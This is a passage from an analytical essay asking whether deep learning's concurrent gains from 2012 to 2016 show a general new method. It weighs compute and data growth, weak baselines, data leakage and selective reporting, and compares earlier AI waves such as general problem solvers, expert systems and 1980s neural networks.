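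Constantin found no jump in strategy games that she could attribute to deep learning. Ratings of chess programs had risen in a fairly straight line for decades. The one visible jump, in 2008, coincided with faster hardware and a program that used no neural networks. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* measures that jump as four years of progress at the previous rate, and finds no jump of more than ten years between 1984 and 2018. Giraffe, a deep learning chess program that appeared in 2015, was only about as strong as the best programs of the late 1990s. In Go, Constantin accepted that AlphaGo was much stronger than its predecessors, but it also had far more hardware and data. DeepMind's tests showed that multiplying the hardware brought only modest, steady gains in playing strength.

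She saw no jump in language tasks either. Programs had gradually improved at the analogy questions once used in American college entrance tests, until they did about as well as the average applicant. None of the analogy programs on her list used deep learning. Neural networks first appeared in 2014 on a test of choosing the sentence that answers a question, but they were not much better than the best systems of 2013. The leading program for recognising paraphrases used an older mathematical technique.

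Constantin drew no firm conclusion about progress in translation or Atari games. Her BLEU scores for translation came from different languages and tests, which made them hard to compare. For example, the best Arabic-to-English systems scored about 48 in 2008 and about 40 in 2012, but translation is very unlikely to have got worse. She thought Google's new system might be a real advance because human raters much preferred it to the old one, but she couldn't confirm this from the BLEU scores. She counted no Atari scores from before deep learning, which is a little too strict, since DeepMind compared its networks with earlier learning programs. However, those programs were too recent to provide a trend.

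Based on her results, she speculated that deep learning might be best suited to sensory data such as images and sound, and less suited to symbols and concepts. If so, the new method would be general only within perception, a much narrower shift than the few-methods hypothesis predicts.

She later corrected her claim that image recognition was slowing down. She had based it on each year adding fewer percentage points of accuracy than the last, but critics pointed out that this has to happen to any score that cannot exceed 100%. When she plotted the logarithm of the error instead, progress from 2010 to 2016 was roughly a straight line with a jump in 2012. A follow-up on six image benchmarks showed continued improvement on all of them except possibly handwritten digits, where the error was already tiny. She now expected more computing power and data to keep bringing steady gains wherever deep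 learning worked.

She agreed with Brundage that researchers had found general ways to build narrow systems. The jumps in images and speech were her most suggestive evidence for anything more general than that, but she wasn't sure they exceeded what extra computing power would have produced. She also couldn't find any measurements of how well systems carried what they learned from one task to another. She concluded that recent progress gave no reason to think existing algorithms were already general-purpose, though she left open whether they could become so.

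Her flat trends should lower an observer's confidence, but how much depends on whether they count as failures. With the odds from the made-up example in the previous section, two jumps and two failures would raise the probability of a general method from 5% to only 27%. If the two flat areas did not count as failures, it would be 65%. At least some of them can arguably be discounted. A trend line for analogy questions on which nobody had used a deep network doesn't show what one could have done, and a single student wrote Giraffe, which competed with programs that experts had tuned for decades. The question-answering test is a better example of a failure, because researchers had tried neural networks on it and seen no unusual gains.

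### What had not improved

Some abilities had improved little by the end of 2016. At the June 2015 finals of a robotics contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, robots fell over while trying to open doors and climb out of vehicles, and the better teams relied mainly on conventional engineering and human operators. Robotics laboratories had begun to use deep learning, but it had not produced an advance comparable to AlexNet.

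Reasoning with everyday knowledge had advanced no further. A contest in July 2016 used Winograd schemas, sentences in which the reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", for example, a program has to work out that "it" is the trophy. The best program got 58% right, compared with about 45% for guessing and over 90% for people. DeepMind's system showed a similar weakness in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where it could not plan a long series of steps.

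In 2016, machine reading was at an earlier stage than image or speech recognition. SQuAD, a benchmark introduced that year, asks a program to find the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage and scores how much its answer overlaps with the correct one. The best score was 67 out of 100 in August 2016 and, according to AI Index, reached 95 by May 2019, so the weak language results of 2016 did not reflect a lasting limit.

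### The six tasks against the five conditions

Classifying photographs is the only task that comes close to meeting all five conditions, though its earlier trend covers only two contests. Speech recognition meets the other conditions well, but its 2011 gain is much clearer when compared with similar systems than with the record. The remaining four tasks add less breadth than four fully independent tasks would. The Atari networks borrowed heavily from image recognition, and AlphaGo treated the board much like a picture, so both are less independent of the ImageNet result than the Merck contest is.

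| Task | Same method? | Unrelated to the other tasks? | Within the same few years? | Above the earlier trend? | Fair baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Yes | Yes | Yes, 2012 | Yes, but the trend covers two contests | Yes, same data and test |
| Telephone speech | Yes, inside an older framework | Yes | Yes, 2011 | Clear against similar systems, doubtful against the record | Yes |
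| Drug molecules | Mostly, averaged with other models | Yes | Yes, 2012 | Unknown, a single contest | Partly, Merck's own method |
| Atari games | Yes, with Q-learning | Partly, shares image networks | Yes, 2013 to 2015 | Unknown, the benchmark was new | Partly, few earlier programs |
| Translation | Yes | Mostly, shares word prediction with speech | Near the end, 2014 to 2016 | Unclear, the tests changed each year | Mixed in 2014, good in 2016 |
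| Go | Partly, with search | Partly, shares image networks | Near the end, 2015 to 2016 | Disputed | No, far more hardware |

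## Could something other than a better method explain the gains?

A run of gains like the one from 2012 to 2016 could have two other explanations. Faster computers and larger datasets might have raised scores whatever method researchers used. Or some of the gains might be illusory, because researchers compared the new method with poor versions of the old one or published only their successes. Either cause could affect many tasks at once, so gains on further tasks do little to rule it out.

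### Cheaper computing and more data

The main techniques behind AlexNet were more than twenty years old in 2012. Yann LeCun and colleagues had used the same basic learning procedure in 1989 to train a convolutional network to read handwritten postcodes. The fast graphics processors and the million labelled photographs were new. Krizhevsky and colleagues expected faster processors and bigger datasets alone to improve their results. A sceptic could therefore say that faster hardware and more data had simply made an old method practical by 2012.

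Cheaper computing can produce broad progress without a common method. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected records from chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration, and estimated that computing power explains between 49% and 94% of the variation in performance, depending on the task. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of about 240 rating points in both chess and Go, and with three-day weather forecasts that were a third of a degree more accurate. Most of these programs have little in common besides the computers they run on, so anyone who inferred a general method from their progress would be wrong.

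The percentages may overstate the contribution of computing power, because computers and programs improved over the same years and a statistical comparison can attribute some of the gains from better programs to better computers. Thompson and colleagues attribute 88% of the variation in chess strength to computing power, but they also cite a finding that a modern chess program would have played at Garry Kasparov's level on a 1994 personal computer.

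### How much came from better algorithms?

Researchers can separate the effects of faster hardware and better algorithms by running old programs on new machines and new programs on old ones. Thorsten Koch and colleagues did this for software that solves large planning problems, as Erdil and Besiroglu recount in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022). Over about twenty years, the hardware became 20 times faster. Better algorithms sped up the software by a further 9 times on one class of problem and about 50 times on another.

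Andrej Karpathy applied techniques invented after 1989 to LeCun's network from that year, without adding data or computing power. They cut its error rate by more than half, so better methods helped even at the old scale. But when he tried a miniature version of a newer design that does very well on large datasets, it performed poorly with so little computing power.

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) measured how much computing a network needs to match AlexNet's accuracy at classifying photographs. That amount fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, while Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, gave about an 11-fold improvement. The 44-fold figure is rough because AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after two-thirds of its training. If training had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold.

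Erdil and Besiroglu divided the improvement in accuracy itself among its causes. When two causes work together, the credit for each depends on which one the analyst adds first, so Erdil and Besiroglu averaged the credit over every possible order. This average is called the Shapley value. Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, a network from the team that won the 2015 contest, they attribute 65% of the improvement to algorithms and 35% to computing. Data contributed nothing because both networks learned from the same pictures. Between AlexNet and a very large network from about 2020, they attribute about 44% each to algorithms and computing, and the other 12% to data.

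Cheaper computing therefore explains perhaps a third of the progress in the three years after AlexNet. The estimate doesn't cover the jump from hand-designed methods to AlexNet. More data can't explain AlexNet's lead over the runner-up, which had the same pictures, though the network may have benefited more from a larger dataset than the runner-up's method did.

Speech recognition offers a more direct comparison: according to a 2012 review by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, a deep network trained on 309 hours of recordings cut the error rate on telephone speech to 18.5%, while the older sound-matching model needed 2,000 hours to reach 18.6%. More data helped the older model too, but the deep network matched it with less than a sixth as much.

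### Language models and the problem of scale

The division is harder to make for language models. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that a method from 2012 would have needed about 22,000 times as much computing to match one from 2023. In their main model, they treated this saving as the same for small and large systems because they saw little sign in their data that it differed.

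Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment and at first couldn't. They trained small networks with and without the main inventions of the period. Together the inventions gave a 7.9-fold saving, well short of the 21.7-fold saving expected from multiplying their separate effects. Even with published estimates added for improvements they had not tested, the total was below 100-fold.

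Gundlach and colleagues found much of the missing efficiency when they compared designs at several sizes. The LSTM, a standard design before 2017, reads text one word at a time. The Transformer, introduced that year, relates all the words in a passage to one another at once. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending the trend to the computing budgets of 2023 gives a factor of 352 for the switch to early Transformers. A better rule for dividing computing between a bigger network and more text adds a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that the researchers could reconstruct.

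If these findings are right, how much progress came from algorithms depends on the amount of computing power and on the baseline. Most of the Transformer's advantage appears only with a great deal of computing power. A series of ever larger Transformers of one modern type seems to gain 63% in efficiency every year when measured against an LSTM, but its advantage over a plain Transformer of the same size stays constant at a factor of about 2.

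The figure of 352 is a long extrapolation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the LSTM experiments used fewer than 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, so the estimate for 2023 extrapolates about 100,000-fold beyond them. It also argues that better training text may account for much of what researchers had been calling algorithmic progress.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026, Patel and Han tested whether better data could explain the gains. They paired published training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years and trained small models on the combinations. By 2025, better text had reduced the computing needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. Together these would give a factor of 44, but the joint improvement they measured was 1.57-fold a year, or only about 15-fold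 over six years. All the recipes used Transformers, so the experiment leaves out the switch to Transformers, the largest change that Gundlach and colleagues identified. Patel and Han also think that computing savings are the wrong measure of work on the models, because that work mattered more for letting developers train much larger systems without the training breaking down.

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025. They attribute 80 to 90% of the leading models' performance to training compute. Training compute at the frontier grew roughly 5,000-fold, while algorithmic progress shared by all developers was worth a factor of 7.5.

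Compute and algorithms look more equal as yearly rates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about 5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 2- to 6-fold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of achieving a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering fell 5- to 10-fold a year, and attributes a factor of about 3 a year to better algorithms.

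### Is the ability to use computing itself the advance?

A defender of deep learning can accept all these figures and still argue that older methods could not have produced the same results with the same computing power. On this view, the ability to use that computing power is the technological change, so it makes little sense to subtract the effect of computing power from the gains.

A made-up example shows why the reply is persuasive. An old and a new method both start with an error rate of 50%. Each tenfold increase in computing cuts the old method's error rate by a tenth and the new one's by a fifth. After four such increases, the old method's error rate is 32.8% and the new one's is 20.5%. The Shapley procedure credits computing with 79% of the fall from 50% to 20.5% and the new method with 21%. This makes the new method look unimportant, but without it the error rate would have fallen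 by 17.2 points instead of 29.5. The other 12.3 points required both the new method and the extra computing, so any way of dividing them between the two is a convention.

Gains that depend on more computing are evidence of a better method only where someone has shown that rival methods couldn't have used that computing as well. Gundlach and colleagues provide such evidence for Transformers over LSTMs, because the gap between them widened as computing grew. Chess doesn't meet this condition, since old programs also play much better on modern hardware. We can't tell whether AlphaGo does, because Brundage found no earlier Go program that had run on a comparable machine.

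Cheap computing may also have influenced which methods researchers developed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers produced algorithms suited to large scales because computing power was growing. If it had stayed scarce, they might have worked on methods that need less of it. If so, deep learning's lead is partly a result of which methods researchers chose to develop.

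The same work gives an extreme model of how the two causes interact, C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. While A is smaller than T, better algorithms raise capability in proportion. Once A exceeds T, improving the algorithms further has no effect until T exceeds A again. A method that depends on scale in roughly this way can be a real technological shift, but forecasters should expect its gains to continue only while computing keeps growing.

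### Weak baselines

Some reported gains never happened. A new method can look like an improvement only because researchers compared it with a weak baseline, an old method they chose badly or didn't tune, so almost anything new would beat it.

Lin (2018), in *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines*, made this complaint about his own field, document search. He examined two recent papers in which neural networks beat their baselines, and found that a well-tuned older program did at least as well as the networks. In *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2019), including Lin, then collected 109 papers that used the same test, a set of 249 search topics from a 2004 contest. Its usual score, average precision, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the results.

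Researchers reported improvements for a decade while the scores showed no upward trend. The best score in the collection was 0.369, from 2009. A third of the papers compared their method with a baseline worse than the median entry in the original contest. Of the 18 papers that used neural networks, 12 failed to beat a standard older program with default settings.

Yang and colleagues also added five neural models, one at a time, to a well-tuned older program that scored 0.303. Only one model produced a statistically significant improvement, to 0.315. They conceded that the networks might do better with the much larger records of user behaviour that search companies hold.

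A year after his complaint, Lin withdrew it in *The neural hype, justified!* (2021) because of the progress made since. A sign of that progress was already in the earlier review, where a new system using a language model previously trained on large amounts of text scored 0.538 on a second measure of ranking quality, compared with 0.472 for the best of the five models. Lin had been right that the evidence was poor, but neural networks soon worked in document search.

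*Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, 2019) examined 18 papers that proposed deep learning methods for recommender systems, which suggest products or articles to users. The papers came from four leading conference series between 2015 and 2018, and the researchers could reproduce only 7 with the original code and data. They compared these seven with simple methods, such as recommending what similar users liked, after trying 35 settings for each simple method on each dataset. The simple methods often beat six of the seven networks. The seventh beat them but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear method. In one test, showing every user the same list of the most popular items put the right item in the top five 54% of the time, compared with 42% for the neural network.

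A larger study by the same group, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019), found that simple methods could beat 11 of 12 reproducible networks. The mistake spreads easily because, once a few networks have beaten badly tuned rivals, later papers compare new networks only with those earlier networks. A new network may then be a real improvement over a weak one but still perform worse than the method it was supposed to replace.

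Weak baselines are also a problem in physics. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed papers that used machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow. Of 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard numerical method, 60 used a weak baseline. Researchers can easily make such a comparison unfair by accident. For example, a network looks very fast if they time it against a solver that is computing a much more accurate answer.

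### Leakage and selective reporting

Data leakage happens when information about the test answers reaches the training data, so a system scores better on the test than it would on new cases. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), Kapoor and Narayanan studied the problem across the sciences that had adopted machine learning. The version published in 2023 lists 17 fields in which reviewers had found leakage, affecting 294 papers.

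Kapoor and Narayanan's detailed example is civil war prediction. Several papers had reported that complex machine learning models did far better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. In one, the researchers had filled gaps in the historical records by using the training and test cases together, which put information about the answers into the training data. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected such errors, the complex models did not do meaningfully better than logistic regression.

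Selective reporting can make a useless method look like a broad advance. Suppose 50 teams try such a method, each on an unrelated task and each with a 10% chance of a lucky gain. About five will see a gain. If the other 45 publish nothing, readers see one method improving five unrelated tasks within a few years. McGreivy and Hakim found evidence that publication bias of this kind is widespread in their field, as is outcome reporting bias, in which researchers run several tests and report only the ones that went well.

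### How one error can look like broad progress

Document search, product recommendation, fluid flow and civil wars are unrelated subjects, but papers on all four reported that machine learning had overtaken older methods. In each field, reviewers found that many of the reported gains came from faulty comparisons. The comparisons were faulty for the same reasons in all four fields. Researchers usually understand their own new method best and spend most of their time tuning it, and journals prefer to publish improvements. The same habits occur in every field that adopts a fashionable method.

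Recommendation and search would have met most of the five conditions for concurrent gains. The tasks differ from those involving photographs and telephone calls, the papers used deep learning, and they came out within a few years of each other. They fail only the fair-baseline condition, and readers could not have known that from the published results.

Weak baselines are a much less likely explanation for the gains in image recognition. The organisers of the ImageNet contest withheld the test answers, and specialists in the older methods entered systems they had tuned to win. Few ordinary papers tune their baselines that hard. The 2011 speech result is less secure because its baseline was a simple system, but deep networks later beat heavily refined systems too.

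### Tables of data

Businesses and hospitals keep much of their data in tables, with a row for each customer or patient and a column for each fact about them. A general method should be able to make predictions from such data, but deep learning had trouble doing so for years. The main alternative was the boosted decision tree, which adds up the results of many small sets of yes-or-no questions.

In 2022 Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Amitai Armon tested several deep networks that their designers had presented as better than boosted trees. The trees generally won, even on tables from the papers that had introduced the networks. Each network tended to do well on the tables its designers had chosen and worse on the others, as one would expect from selective reporting. That year Léo Grinsztajn and colleagues found a similar result on 45 datasets, after searching extensively for good settings for both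 kinds of method. Trees stayed ahead on tables of around 10,000 rows. They handled irrelevant columns better, as well as abrupt changes, such as a risk that jumps at a certain age.

TabPFN, which Noah Hollmann and colleagues published in *Nature* in January 2025, changed this for smaller tables. It is a Transformer trained in advance on millions of artificial tables. Given a new table, it reads the rows with known answers and predicts the rest without further training. On tables of up to 10,000 rows, it did better in about three seconds than a combination of older methods did after four hours of tuning. Later in 2025, Nick Erickson and colleagues compared many methods on 51 tables in a benchmark called TabArena. Networks trained in advance did best on the smaller tables. Boosted trees remained strong competitors, but other deep networks had caught up with them when given enough time for tuning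 and allowed to combine several models.

Tabular data is therefore evidence against deep learning's generality in the decade after AlexNet, and weaker evidence for it since then. Deep learning's later success on tables used the Transformer, a design invented for language, as the few-methods hypothesis would predict. But it also needed a new idea, training on artificial tables, and came far too late to count among the concurrent gains of 2012 to 2016.

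### Checks for each explanation

Each rival explanation predicts something that a real advance does not, so researchers can test for it.

| Rival explanation | Check | Result that favours a better method |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper computing | Run the old and new methods with equal computing, at several scales | The new method leads, and its lead holds or grows with scale |
| More data | Train both methods on the same data | The new method still leads |
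| Weak baseline | Let specialists in the old method tune it, with the same budget | The gain survives |
| Data leakage | Test on cases collected after training ended | The score barely falls |
| Selective reporting | List the tasks before anyone tries the method, and publish every result | Most of the listed tasks improve |

Methods need to be compared at several scales because a test at one small scale can miss a real advance, as it did in Karpathy's experiment with the 1989 network. Large-scale tests are expensive, and few people want to pay for them on a method they have abandoned. Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on scaling up LSTMs, while many researchers had spent years working out how to scale Transformers. They acknowledge that more tuning might have narrowed the gap between the two, so even the best evidence that Transformers use computing power better may rest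 partly on a weak baseline.

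## Did earlier waves of AI show the same breadth before they failed?

At least four times before deep learning, one family of AI techniques seemed to work on many different problems: general problem solvers in the 1960s, expert systems in the 1980s, neural networks in the late 1980s, and kernel methods around 2000. The first two periods ended in AI winters. If their early successes were as broad as those of 2012 to 2016, an observer who took breadth as evidence of a real technological shift would have been badly wrong at least twice.

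### General problem solvers, 1956 to 1973

Early AI researchers noticed that solving many problems means finding a series of permitted moves from a starting situation to a goal. A program that searched well for such moves could in principle prove theorems, play chess and plan a robot's movements. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw began building the General Problem Solver on this idea in 1957. It compared the current situation with the goal and looked for a move that would reduce the difference. In 1969 George Ernst and Newell reported that it had solved eleven kinds of problem, including integrating formulas, parsing sentences and getting missionaries and cannibals across a river. That is nearly twice the six tasks usually credited to deep learning by 2016.

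In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council, the country's main funder of university science, asked the mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's view of AI. His survey, published with several replies in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), questioned whether AI was a single field. He thought practical automation and computer models of the brain both had clear aims and some respectable results, but that automation was closer to control engineering, and brain modelling to biology, than they were to each other. Only a third kind of work, which he called "building robots" and which included programs for games and puzzles, could link the two. He thought it was failing to do so, and expected the field to split up over the next 25 years.

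His reason was that general methods kept producing worse results than detailed knowledge. Dendral, a program that worked out the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements, did well because its builders had studied the chemistry extremely carefully. After 25 years of effort, chess programs played at the level of English county club members, and their way of judging positions came from human players. Lighthill also compared AI with what ordinary engineers had achieved in the same period, in effect using their work as a fair baseline. Regulators had accepted that an automatic landing system for aircraft, built with classical control methods, would fail less than once in ten million times.

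Lighthill blamed many of the failures on the "combinatorial explosion", the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program has to consider as a problem gets larger. If each step offers ten choices, looking n steps ahead means examining 10ⁿ sequences, so a computer a thousand times faster can search only three steps further in the same time. He concluded that in theorem proving the explosion quickly cancelled out any benefit from better computers.

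The replies disputed his categories more than his evidence. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland argued that the third group was basic research with its own aim of finding the general principles behind intelligent behaviour. John McCarthy, who had founded Stanford's AI laboratory, thought the landing system was a poor comparison because it had radio guidance and a clear runway, whereas landing on a dirt strip with cows and potholes would need AI. But McCarthy conceded in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that researchers now and then invented a scheme that could supposedly handle any problem, provided someone gave the machine the specific knowledge a human has about it. He named the General Problem Solver as an example and admitted that such schemes had led to published predictions that failed. The condition about specific knowledge became very important in the 1980s.

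Early AI meets the condition of a shared method but does badly on the others. The problems were puzzles, or tasks that researchers had simplified until a search could handle them, such as stacking coloured blocks on an imaginary table. The successes came slowly, over more than a decade. Hardly any of the tasks had a score that people had tracked over time, and where a conventional method existed, it usually performed better. An observer who required gains above trend against a fair baseline would not have mistaken these successes for a real technological shift.

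Funding fell in both Britain and the United States. British academics and their funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade after Lighthill's survey. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999) reports that the US defence research agency cut its support in the late 1970s because the work had produced little of clear military use. The agency had also begun to pay for specific projects instead of whole laboratories.

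### Expert systems

Some researchers had already concluded that programs needed knowledge more than they needed general methods. Slides from 1985, *Knowledge Based Systems Concepts Techniques Examples*, call this change an "AI Paradigm Shift" and date it to about 1970 to 1972. The shift led to expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge to a narrow task.

An expert system has two main parts. The first is a collection of rules, each with conditions and a conclusion. Under one rule for structural engineers, metal fatigue is a danger if the part is metal, the stress is above 90% of a critical level, the load will recur between 1,000 and 10,000 times, and the engineer can accept an error of 5 to 30% in the analysis. The second part, the inference engine, selects which rules to apply. Some engines work forward from known facts until they reach a conclusion. Others work backward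 from the question, finding rules whose conclusions would answer it and checking their conditions by applying further rules or asking the user.

The engine contains no knowledge of the subject, so in theory a developer can build a new expert system by replacing the rules. Researchers at Stanford tested this with Mycin, a program that advised doctors on infections. *Use of the MYCIN Inference Engine* describes how, in 1974, Bill van Melle replaced the medical rules with fifteen from a Pontiac service manual, and the program could then diagnose faults in a car horn. His project grew into Emycin, an engine for building other systems.

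By the mid-1980s expert systems had spread into medicine, chemistry, ore prospecting and computer configuration. Buchanan (1986), in *Expert systems*, listed about sixty in field tests or routine use. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* later found records of 440 in use and concluded that expert systems had reached all but a few areas of business.

Some of the gains were real. R1, also known as XCON, checked orders for Digital Equipment Corporation computers and worked out how to fit about 90 components together. Three earlier attempts to automate the job with conventional programming had failed. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) reported in *Expert Systems* that R1 handled over 97% of orders for one family of machines and was said to repay its development cost every few months.

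R1 is unusual in having a comparison. Most claims about expert systems rested on accounts of individual projects, with no benchmark, earlier trend or competing method to compare them with. The survey counted systems that someone had written about, and companies rarely write about their failures. The tasks also varied less than the industries that used the systems. Software Memories' *AI memories*, the recollections of an analyst who worked with AI companies in the 1980s, says that many applications were some form of diagnosis. Diagnosing a sick patient takes different knowledge from diagnosing a broken machine, but much the same reasoning.

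Developers also chose their tasks carefully. Bobrow and colleagues recommended problems that an expert solves in an hour or two, and warned against those that depend on common sense, understanding English or complicated geometry. This was sensible advice for a company, but 440 successes on tasks chosen this way are weak evidence of how the systems would have performed on the tasks developers avoided.

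The boom nevertheless convinced many people. A 1988 Los Angeles Times review of *The Rise of the Expert Company* said the book left little doubt that AI was dramatically changing how some large American corporations worked. In early 1990, *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now*, published in a Cutter Information Corp. trade newsletter, counted several hundred medium to large working systems and several thousand smaller ones, and expected 1991 and 1992 to be better still. But the same issue reported that the industry had sold about 4,500 medium-priced development tools in 1989, when the newsletter had forecast 7,000.

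Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, traced by telephone a subset of the first wave of commercial systems, drawn from a catalogue compiled in 1987. About a third were still thriving, but most of the others had fallen into disuse or been abandoned between 1987 and 1992. The market turned out to be about a tenth of the $4 billion that forecasters had predicted.

Surprisingly, Gill found that most short-lived systems were abandoned because users did not accept them, developers left, companies struggled to move from building the system to maintaining it, or priorities changed, rather than because the systems missed their technical or economic targets. Many systems would therefore have passed a performance test and still been gone five years later. Some of these managerial problems also came from the technology. A company that loses its developers, for example, may lose the only people who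 understand how several thousand rules affect one another.

### What each new system cost

Expert systems looked easy to adapt to new subjects in the laboratory. Bennett and Engelmore's *Experience Using EMYCIN* describes two systems built on the same engine. The first advised structural engineers and had 170 rules, which took about four person-months to write and test. The second diagnosed bleeding disorders and had about 60 rules, which took three days at roughly an hour per rule. Neither system required significant changes to the engine.

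But the three-day system was a prototype built on the knowledge of a third-year medical student, and no specialist had refined it. Digital Equipment spent over 50 person-years turning R1 from a prototype with about 750 rules into a finished product with about 3,500. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is at least 100,000 hours, or nearly 30 hours for every rule in the final system. The comparison is rough because this figure includes testing and other work besides writing rules, but R1 took about thirty times as many hours per rule as the three-day system.

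One reason is that rules interact. A commenter on Software Memories who helped bring R1 into use recalled that new rules would send the program into an endless loop, and that developers spent hours finding the cause. To control this, they made the rules run in a fixed order, which gave up much of the benefit of an engine that selects which rule to run next. Another reason is that the reusable part was small. In the Dipmeter Advisor, an expert system for interpreting measurements from oil wells, the inference engine took up only about 8% of the program's memory, while the user interface took up 42%.

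Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, calls acquiring and representing this specialised knowledge the major cost of an expert system. That cost explains why the companies that sold engines without the knowledge did badly. Customers wanted systems that already contained the knowledge for their business, and each one was a new project. Dendral's builders had met the same problem by 1970, according to *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter from the Stanford group.

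With enough money, a technology can spread to many tasks even if adapting it to each one is expensive. Senator puts investment in expert systems at around $1 billion in 1985 alone. If a person-year cost $100,000 (an illustrative figure), that would have paid for 10,000 person-years, enough for 200 systems as expensive as R1. Even if most of the money went on hardware and marketing, a few years of such spending could produce several hundred working systems across every kind of industry without making the next one any cheaper to build. The number of applications therefore partly reflects how much people are willing to spend.

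The pioneers disagree about how much this mattered. At a meeting recorded in the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), Edward Feigenbaum, a founder of the field, recalled asking the head of Fujitsu's laboratories what to tell Americans about expert systems and being told that it was "too hard to get the knowledge". Others blamed poor managers, or tools that customers found too complicated. Paul Harmon, who had edited the optimistic newsletter of 1990, now thought there had never been enough demand. Most people at the meeting rejected that, but *The use of expert systems in business transformation*, a survey of British organisations, found very little use of the technology, often in routine roles.

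### Are language models expert systems again?

Senator compares the expert-system boom with the present one. He describes large language models as another way to capture knowledge, learned from internet text instead of interviews with specialists. In both booms he sees inflated expectations, expensive special hardware and a rush of researchers into one technique. At a leading AI conference, the number of papers with language models in their titles rose from two in 2023 to 264 in 2025. He also cites a finding that 95% of companies' pilot projects with generative AI were failing. He thinks the present boom could end in disillusionment, as the earlier one did, lead to a transformation like that of the internet, or settle gradually into realistic uses, which is the outcome he hopes for.

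The parallel is weakest on the point Senator considers most important for expert systems. Getting a language model to do a new task usually starts with written instructions and perhaps a few examples, and doesn't require months of interviews or a new set of rules. Lack of common sense, another fault he lists, has also become a much weaker objection. By 2019 language models answered about 90% of Winograd schemas correctly, far more than the best program of 2016. If language models disappoint, it will probably not be because each new subject needs its own hand-built knowledge.

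His other evidence is harder to use. Paper counts rise during fads as well as real shifts. Failed pilots are ambiguous too, since Gill found that companies abandoned systems that worked. The comparison is more persuasive about organisations than about the technology. Expert systems had to fit into existing databases and working habits, and often did only a small part of a professional's job. For example, doctors gained little from automated diagnosis because they spend little of their time diagnosing. A language model can meet the same obstacles however easily it learns the subject.

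### Neural networks after 1986

Neural networks have a better claim than expert systems to be the forerunner of deep learning. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation, the training method still used in deep learning, could train networks with a hidden layer between input and output. Researchers soon applied backpropagation to tasks with almost nothing in common.

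In 1987 Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg presented NETtalk, a neural network that learned to pronounce English. It read seven letters at a time and chose the sound of the middle one. After training on a transcript of a child's speech, it got 95% of the sounds right on that text and 78% on a further passage. The next year Ning Qian and Sejnowski used a similar network to predict how stretches of a protein fold. It was right for 64.3% of positions, compared with roughly 50 to 55% for older methods. Dean Pomerleau's ALVINN steered a van at Carnegie Mellon University using a camera image, and a 1991 version could learn a road in under five minutes from a human driver's example. Yann LeCun's 1989 network for handwritten postcodes misread 5% of digits, and its successors were reading millions of bank cheques a day by the late 1990s.

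The most impressive result came in backgammon, where Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon learned mainly by playing against itself. In 1992, after training on 300,000 games, it lost 13 points over 51 games against leading human players. A later version, which trained on 1.5 million games and looked further ahead, lost only one point over 40 games against a former world champion.

These tasks are at least as unrelated as those of 2012 to 2016, and the networks for all of them were trained with backpropagation within a period of about six years. The comparisons with other methods are less convincing. When ALVINN first drove a path through the campus woods, a conventional program from the same university drove it about as accurately at twice the speed. Thomas Dietterich, Hermann Hild and Ghulum Bakiri found that a network beat a decision tree at NETtalk's task by a few percentage points, but that a simple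 statistical addition to the tree nearly closed the gap. In 1994 Donald Michie, David Spiegelhalter and Charles Taylor published a comparison of about twenty learning methods on about twenty datasets. Neural networks did well on some datasets, but no method was best overall.

TD-Gammon's success didn't spread easily to other games either. Sebastian Thrun's NeuroChess, which applied similar ideas to chess, lost most of its games against an ordinary free chess program. Backgammon is unusually well suited to learning from self-play because the dice force a program to explore many different positions.

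By the late 1990s many researchers had moved on from neural networks. Networks with many layers were hard to train, partly because the error signal tended to fade as it passed back through the layers. Most labelled datasets were small, and on small datasets simpler methods worked as well with less effort.

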